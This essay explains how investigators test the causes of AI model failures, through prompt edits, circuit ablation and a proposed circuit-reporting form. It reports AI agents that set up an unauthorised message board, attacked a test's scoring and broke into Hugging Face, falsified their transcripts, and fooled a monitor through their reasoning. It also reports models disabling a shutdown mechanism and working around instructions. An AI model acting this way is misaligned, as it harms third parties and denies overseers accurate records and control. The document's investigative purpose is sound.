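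Aditya and Gerson give an example of the residual left after removing one cause from a model's context. They asked Kimi K2.5, an open model, to improve a fundraising email for a company whose files revealed that its main client used its product for mass surveillance. In 65% of runs, the model added a warning to the email. Removing the ethically troubling content lowered the rate to 35%, which means this content accounted for 30 of the 65 percentage points. Removing any other single motive they suspected, such as legal concerns or a wish to protect investors, changed the rate by about 10 points or less. The rate fell to about 3% only when they removed several motives together.

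The effects of these changes were not additive. Moving the company from Myanmar to Sweden made no difference by itself, but it lowered the rate from 18% to 13% once other reasons for the warning were gone. This resembles a backup component that shows an effect only after the main ones are ablated, though the 5-point difference is small. Aditya and Gerson also warn that it can be hard to know what an edit has changed, and replacement activations pose the same problem for circuits.

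### Explanations as predictions

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, describe a system that runs such experiments automatically. They call it CHIVE, for Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits, and developed it in a research programme at Anthropic. It has four steps:

1. Run a model on a set of prompts, with 30 responses to each.
2. Have a second model read the responses and flag unexpected behaviour.
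3. Have an agent run 5 to 15 experiments on each behaviour. In each one, it edits the prompt, runs the model again and measures how often the behaviour occurs.
4. Have a separate judge score how well the experiments support the proposed explanation.

In one case, a Gemma model made a coding error, and the proposed explanation was that a function's parameter names had misled it. If so, renaming the parameters should prevent the error, and anyone who can run the model can check this. Karvonen and colleagues rely only on the measured results of such edits, not on the written explanations, because a language model wrote the explanations and may have left out important details.

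They used those results to test three tools that read activations, including natural language autoencoders. An agent was given a transcript and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. Some agents could also use one of the tools up to five times. None of the tools improved the estimates over reading the transcript alone, for either of the two target models or any of the three families of predicting model. The tools' output usually included both the prompt feature and the behaviour, but almost never indicated whether one caused the other.

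Karvonen and colleagues conclude that causal claims based on such tools are only suggestive evidence. This supports Anthropic's cautious wording, since one of its two tools was a natural language autoencoder. However, most of the behaviours in the study were simpler than a long cyberattack, and the tools may detect more sophisticated behaviour more easily. The study covers only tools that read activations, so it is not evidence against ablation, which changes them.

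Karvonen and colleagues also suggest that investigators report what the transcript shows separately from what only the tools reveal. Otherwise, a reader may count the same evidence twice, once in the model's words and again in a tool's description of them.

### Claims about motive

The companies' reports often discuss the model's motives as well as the causes of its behaviour. *Model forensics* is a recent name for investigating why a model took a harmful action. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, which argues for this work, calls an action misaligned if the AI system knew it violated the user's intent and took it anyway, and a mistake if the system caused harm without realising it. The distinction affects the remedy, because a simple filter may stop a confused model but not one that is trying to get around it.

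Many alarming actions by AI models have turned out to have innocent explanations. For example, some models disabled a shutdown mechanism while solving maths problems because their instructions didn't make clear whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. This looked like self-preservation, but the behaviour disappeared once the instructions made the priority clear.

*Model Incrimination* describes a method in which investigators read the chain of thought for possible explanations, then test them by changing the environment. Since nobody knows the model's true motive, investigators treat agreement between independent experiments as the standard of proof.

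In one case, Kimi K2 Thinking had to add a check to a software library that already contained many errors. In 13% of runs, it broke its instructions by working around the errors instead of fixing them. It did this less often when there were fewer errors, as expected if it was avoiding effort. If it also knew that the user would disapprove, it should have tried to hide the workaround. But when the researchers let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would see, it did not choose a narrower review after using the workaround.

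*If we had a misalignment warning shot* sums up the case as "real laziness, but no substantial evidence of misalignment". This is a good way to report a partial result because it separates a claim that passed a test from one that did not. The paper also lists reasons the second test could have missed misalignment. The model might have recognised the test, misunderstood the choice of review, or been unwilling to cover up its work for some other reason.

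A motive can sound convincing without being tested. *What a tiny arithmetic transformer taught me*, a personal essay, discusses an AI agent that noted in its reasoning that an attack might be unauthorised and then continued. One could say that success mattered more to it than the rule. Had the agent stopped, one could have said just as easily that it understood the rule and decided to respect it. Because this kind of explanation can fit either outcome, it doesn't predict which one will occur.

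The agent belonged to a group that OpenAI was testing in July 2026 and that went on to break into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) write that the agents seemed to attack mainly to understand how the test was scored, and less to steal the answers. The hedge "seemed" is fair because the evidence is what the agents wrote in their reasoning and on a message board the agents had set up without permission.

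About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Of the 533 agents active on the board during the main period of the attack, more than 90% quickly took part. This suggests that the board mattered a great deal, but it doesn't show how much of the attack the board caused. The analysis included only agents that had used the board, so it can't compare them with agents that never found it.

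According to *What a tiny arithmetic transformer taught me*, OpenAI named four contributing patterns: exploiting flaws in the scoring, persisting with apparently impossible tasks, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from other agents. Giving each a percentage would have been misleading, since the patterns probably depended on one another. For instance, an agent that persists with an impossible task has more reason to exploit the scoring.

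Comparing incidents can show that a cause is not a complete explanation. Anthropic calls the configuration error the proximate cause of its own four incidents. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, the testers had deliberately given the models internet access, so an accidental connection did not cause the unauthorised actions there. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs, with Mythos 5 involved in 17 of the 19 actions.

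Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* attributes both sets of incidents to a failure of operational security and to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to take harmful actions. Anthropic published it while its detailed analysis was still under way. The September assessment does not cover the UK incident, though Anthropic said it planned to assess those transcripts too.

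### A form for reporting a circuit

If investigators do find a circuit for a failure, they will need a standard way to report it. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, provide a starting point. Their software library, CircuitKIT, runs six tests on a circuit:

- **Causal patching** gives everything outside the circuit its activations from a corrupted prompt, then computes F.
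- **Ablation** computes F again with zeros or averages as the replacement values.
- **Stability** repeats the search on different samples of prompts and compares the components it selects and how it ranks them.
- **Robustness** repeats the patching test on altered prompts. Some alterations should leave the answer unchanged, such as a paraphrase, and others should change it.
- **Baseline comparison** sets the circuit against random circuits of the same size and against components chosen for their large weights.
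- **Generalisation** divides the circuit's score on a related task by its score on the original one.

CircuitKIT reports negative values of F by default instead of rounding them up to zero, and marks F as invalid when its denominator is close to zero. Both practices matter for failures, where the model may barely prefer the wrong answer. But the six tests do not cover everything an incident report needs. The first two measure whether the circuit is enough to produce the behaviour, and none of the six removes the circuit from an otherwise intact model. They also do not check whether the circuit repeats the model's particular mistakes, a check that Zhang and colleagues recommend.

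The proposed form below adds these missing items. It uses the invented failure with an F of 0.70 and a removal effect of 0.50 as an example, and the other details are also invented.

| Item | What to state | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | The exact mistake | The model names a country's largest city when asked for its capital |
| Prompts | How many, and whether the search used them | 200 questions the model gets wrong and 200 it gets right, none used in the search |
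| Measure | The quantity, how it is averaged, and its raw values | Wrong city's logit minus the capital's, averaged before dividing; 4.0 in the whole model, −1.0 in the empty one |
| Ablation | The replacement values and the parts they replace | Averages over other questions about capitals, for whole heads and MLP layers |
| Circuit size | The number of parts, out of how many | 12 of 156 heads and MLP layers |
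| F | The score and its raw value | 0.70 (the circuit alone gives 2.5) |
| Removal effect | The score, its raw value and the number of failures corrected | 0.50 (the model without the circuit gives 1.5); 34 of 200 corrected (17%) |
| Error agreement | The share of wrong answers reproduced, with correct agreement beside it | 188 of 200 (94%); correct agreement 148 of 200 (74%) |
| Baselines | Results for random circuits of the same size | Best of 100: F of 0.15; removal corrects at most 3 of 200 |
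| Spread | Variation between methods and repeated searches | F from 0.52 to 0.81 with three other ablations; any two of five searches share at least 60% of their parts |
| Rivals | The best competing circuit | One from another search method: F of 0.66, removal effect of 0.47 |
| Residual | What the circuit leaves unexplained, and what is known about it | Alone, the circuit lacks 30% of the shift; without it, 50% of the shift and 166 of 200 failures remain, from parts not yet identified |

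On the scale proposed earlier, this circuit is "a cause". Removing it restores the right answer on 34 prompts, compared with 3 for removing a random circuit. This circuit is not the main cause, because most of the failures remain after it is removed.

The rest of the model can produce 50% of the shift by itself, because it partly duplicates the circuit. The residual has its own line because a reader who sees only an F of 0.70 will probably assume that the rest of the model is responsible for the other 30%. Users would still see the 166 remaining failures after an engineer disabled the circuit. These figures can't be added together, and a report that gives only one should say which it is.

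The residual should also include failures that the investigators never scored. If they had found 260 wrong answers but tested only 200, the other 60 would belong there too. When nobody knows where the residual comes from, the investigators should say so, as Anthropic did when it found no single root cause. Assigning the residual to a plausible candidate, such as the training data, would present that cause as a finding without enough evidence.

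A non-specialist doesn't need the whole form. Two sentences are enough:

> A small group of the model's components is one cause of this mistake, and by itself it gives the same wrong answer as the full model to 94% of the test questions. Switching it off corrects only 17% of the mistakes, because other parts of the model, not yet identified, can also produce them.

The summary leaves out 0.70 and 0.50 because both are shares of a difference in logits. Most people would take "explains 70% of the failure" to mean that fixing the circuit would prevent 70% of the mistakes, but it would prevent 17%.

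### What outsiders can check

Anyone can repeat these tests on an open model if the investigators publish the circuit, prompts and code. Outsiders can't run the ablations on a closed model, but they can check some of the form. They can use the raw values to recalculate F and the removal effect and to see whether a small denominator has inflated either. The counts show how many failures each percentage is based on.

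Outsiders with ordinary access to the model can also test an explanation's predictions. Suppose the investigators say that the circuit in the example retrieves a country's most famous city. The model should then make more mistakes about countries whose largest city is much better known than the capital. If it doesn't, the account of what the circuit computes is probably wrong. More mistakes would be consistent with the account, but another mechanism could also cause them.

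Reproducing an incident is harder. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* notes that investigators need at least the full message history and copies of the file system, and that these may not be enough if the model interacted with live services. Investigators who rely on public access to the model may also encounter safeguards that were switched off during the incident, as they were in Anthropic's tests.

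Published transcripts, such as the one Anthropic released from the Mythos 5 incident, let readers check quotations and judge what evidence the model had at each point. It may help to read that transcript first without the model's reasoning. One of Anthropic's automated monitors flagged about 50% of the actions when the reasoning was removed, but only about 1% when it was included, because the reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated.

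Evidence about a model's behaviour can also be incomplete or false. According to The Record, Anthropic uses a smaller model to summarise Mythos 5's chain of thought, so anyone who sees only the summaries can't check what they omit. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents found ways to make their transcripts show different commands from the ones they ran. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications of this kind in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated.

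Some outsiders get temporary access. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, which shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts with them and did not pay them for the assessment. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their account, so they stated at the top that, except where noted, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions. A report on a circuit could include a similar statement if the developer keeps the circuit's details secret. Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR to independently investigate Anthropic's incidents, initially for eight weeks, and Anthropic employees may share confidential information with the investigators.

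A developer that will not give such access could still allow a limited test of a circuit. It could commit to one circuit in advance, for example by depositing the details with a third party, and then let outsiders choose new prompts that the model gets wrong. The developer would run the circuit on those prompts and return its answers so that the outsiders could calculate error agreement. They would have to trust the developer to run the deposited circuit, unless the third party could run it too.
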